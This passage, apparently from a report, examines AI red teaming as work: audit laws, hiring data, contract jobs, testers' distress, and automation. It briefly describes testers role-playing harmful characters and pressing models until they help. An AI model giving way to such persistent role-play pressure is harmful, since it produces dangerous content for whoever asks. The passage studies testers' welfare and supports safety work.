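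Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits should create work for outsiders, though perhaps more for auditors than for red teamers, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised doesn't require writing adversarial prompts.

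In SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report*, 95% of organisations said that regulation affects whom they hire, compared with 40% in 2025. A jump that large may partly reflect a change in the question or in who answered it. The survey also covers all cybersecurity jobs and all kinds of regulation, so it does not show how many red teaming jobs, if any, AI laws have created.

### Insecure work and disturbing material

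Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research compare red teaming with content moderation, the job of reviewing posts for social media companies. Those companies first relied on their own engineers and later moved much of the work to contractors, often overseas. The researchers see AI companies starting to do the same. Their essay is based on earlier research rather than a new study or information from inside Microsoft, so it identifies risks but does not measure how common they are.

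An employee usually has a secure job but may not be free to refuse unpleasant assignments or criticise the company publicly. A contractor may have no job security and little chance of promotion. It is also harder to establish who is responsible for workers' conditions when a developer hires a data company that then hires people in several countries for small tasks.

According to CyberSN, contract jobs made up 9.7% of American offensive security postings in the first nine months of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier. This is limited evidence of how common temporary work is. Many of these contractors may be well-paid consultants, and the count would miss most people who write and label prompts through a crowdwork platform.

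Red teaming can also be distressing in a way that content moderation is not, because testers have to invent harmful scenarios as well as read harmful text. A tester might play a racist or a trafficker, plan what that person would ask, and press the model until it helps. They then read the answer closely enough to record how harmful it is, and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this role play creates mental health risks of its own, because the tester produces the material together with the model.

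The interview study *AURA* (2024) found that the better workers were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful. One red teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues gave the job's motto as "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work". Psychologists call distress caused by acting against one's own ethical beliefs "moral injury", and testers may feel it even when they know their work protects people.

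Good evidence shows that content moderation can cause lasting harm, including post-traumatic stress disorder. There is much less evidence about red teamers, and Gillespie and colleagues say that little research has measured the psychological effects on them. It would be wrong to apply moderators' rates of illness to red teamers, who may see less material but be more involved in creating it. Red teamers' work also varies, since one tester may spend a week looking for exposed passwords and another may spend it testing for child abuse content.

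To support testers, employers and organisers have tried warning them about the subject beforehand, letting them choose or refuse topics, encouraging breaks and sometimes monitoring their mood. Some companies offer counselling. But a contractor paid by the task loses money by taking a break, and one who fears losing the contract may not admit to being upset. Secrecy agreements can prevent testers from describing their work to friends, although support from other people in the same job appears to be among the most effective kinds of help. The organisers of DEF CON 31 had therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that testers may need a therapist even if none of them asks for one.

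Changing the task itself may help more. One worker in *AURA* found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts because "I didn't come up with this". But testers cannot find new harms with a fixed list. The professional testers Deng and colleagues observed were more reluctant to make content more harmful when they wrote as themselves or in the first person than when they described somebody else. Writing about a character in the third person might therefore give testers some distance and still let them invent prompts, but the study did not measure whether they felt better.

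### Whether automation removes the jobs

Automated attackers could reduce red teamers' exposure to this material, but they could also replace some of their work. Contract workers who write many similar prompts are probably most at risk, since a model can now produce thousands of them cheaply. This is an inference from what the tools can do, as no study appears to have tracked which AI red teamers lost work over time.

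Surveys across cybersecurity suggest that AI has changed more jobs than it has removed. In the SANS workforce survey, 74% of organisations said AI had changed their teams, but only 16% named staff cuts as an effect. The cuts affected security analysts most, at 32%, followed by threat intelligence analysts and incident responders. People have often entered the profession through these jobs. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) also reports that the losses fall mainly on beginners. If this continues, AI red teaming could later run short of experienced recruits, many of whom start in such jobs.

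CyberSN counted 26.6% fewer job postings for penetration testers in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and 12.4% fewer for red teamers. Automation is one possible cause, but the figures cover a single quarter in a weak year for cybersecurity hiring, and postings for application security engineers rose 9.9%. A drop in postings also doesn't show whether companies replaced their testers with automation or kept them and stopped hiring.

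A SANS Institute survey of 536 security and IT practitioners (2026) found that 61% used AI in red team work, the first time a majority had done so. Some of the human work is moving toward finding new attacks for automated tools to use. The Horizon3.ai engineer, for example, would look for new ways to attack AI agents and build them into a product that runs penetration tests automatically. This could replace many hours of repeated testing at the company's clients, but the company still offered up to $280,000 for someone to find the attacks.

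Gillespie and colleagues doubt that companies can fully automate judgments about harm, and they see a risk in expecting automation to solve the problem. A company that believes the work will soon disappear has less reason to spend money on counselling or secure contracts. If software handles the easy cases, the remaining workers may also spend more of their day on the worst ones.
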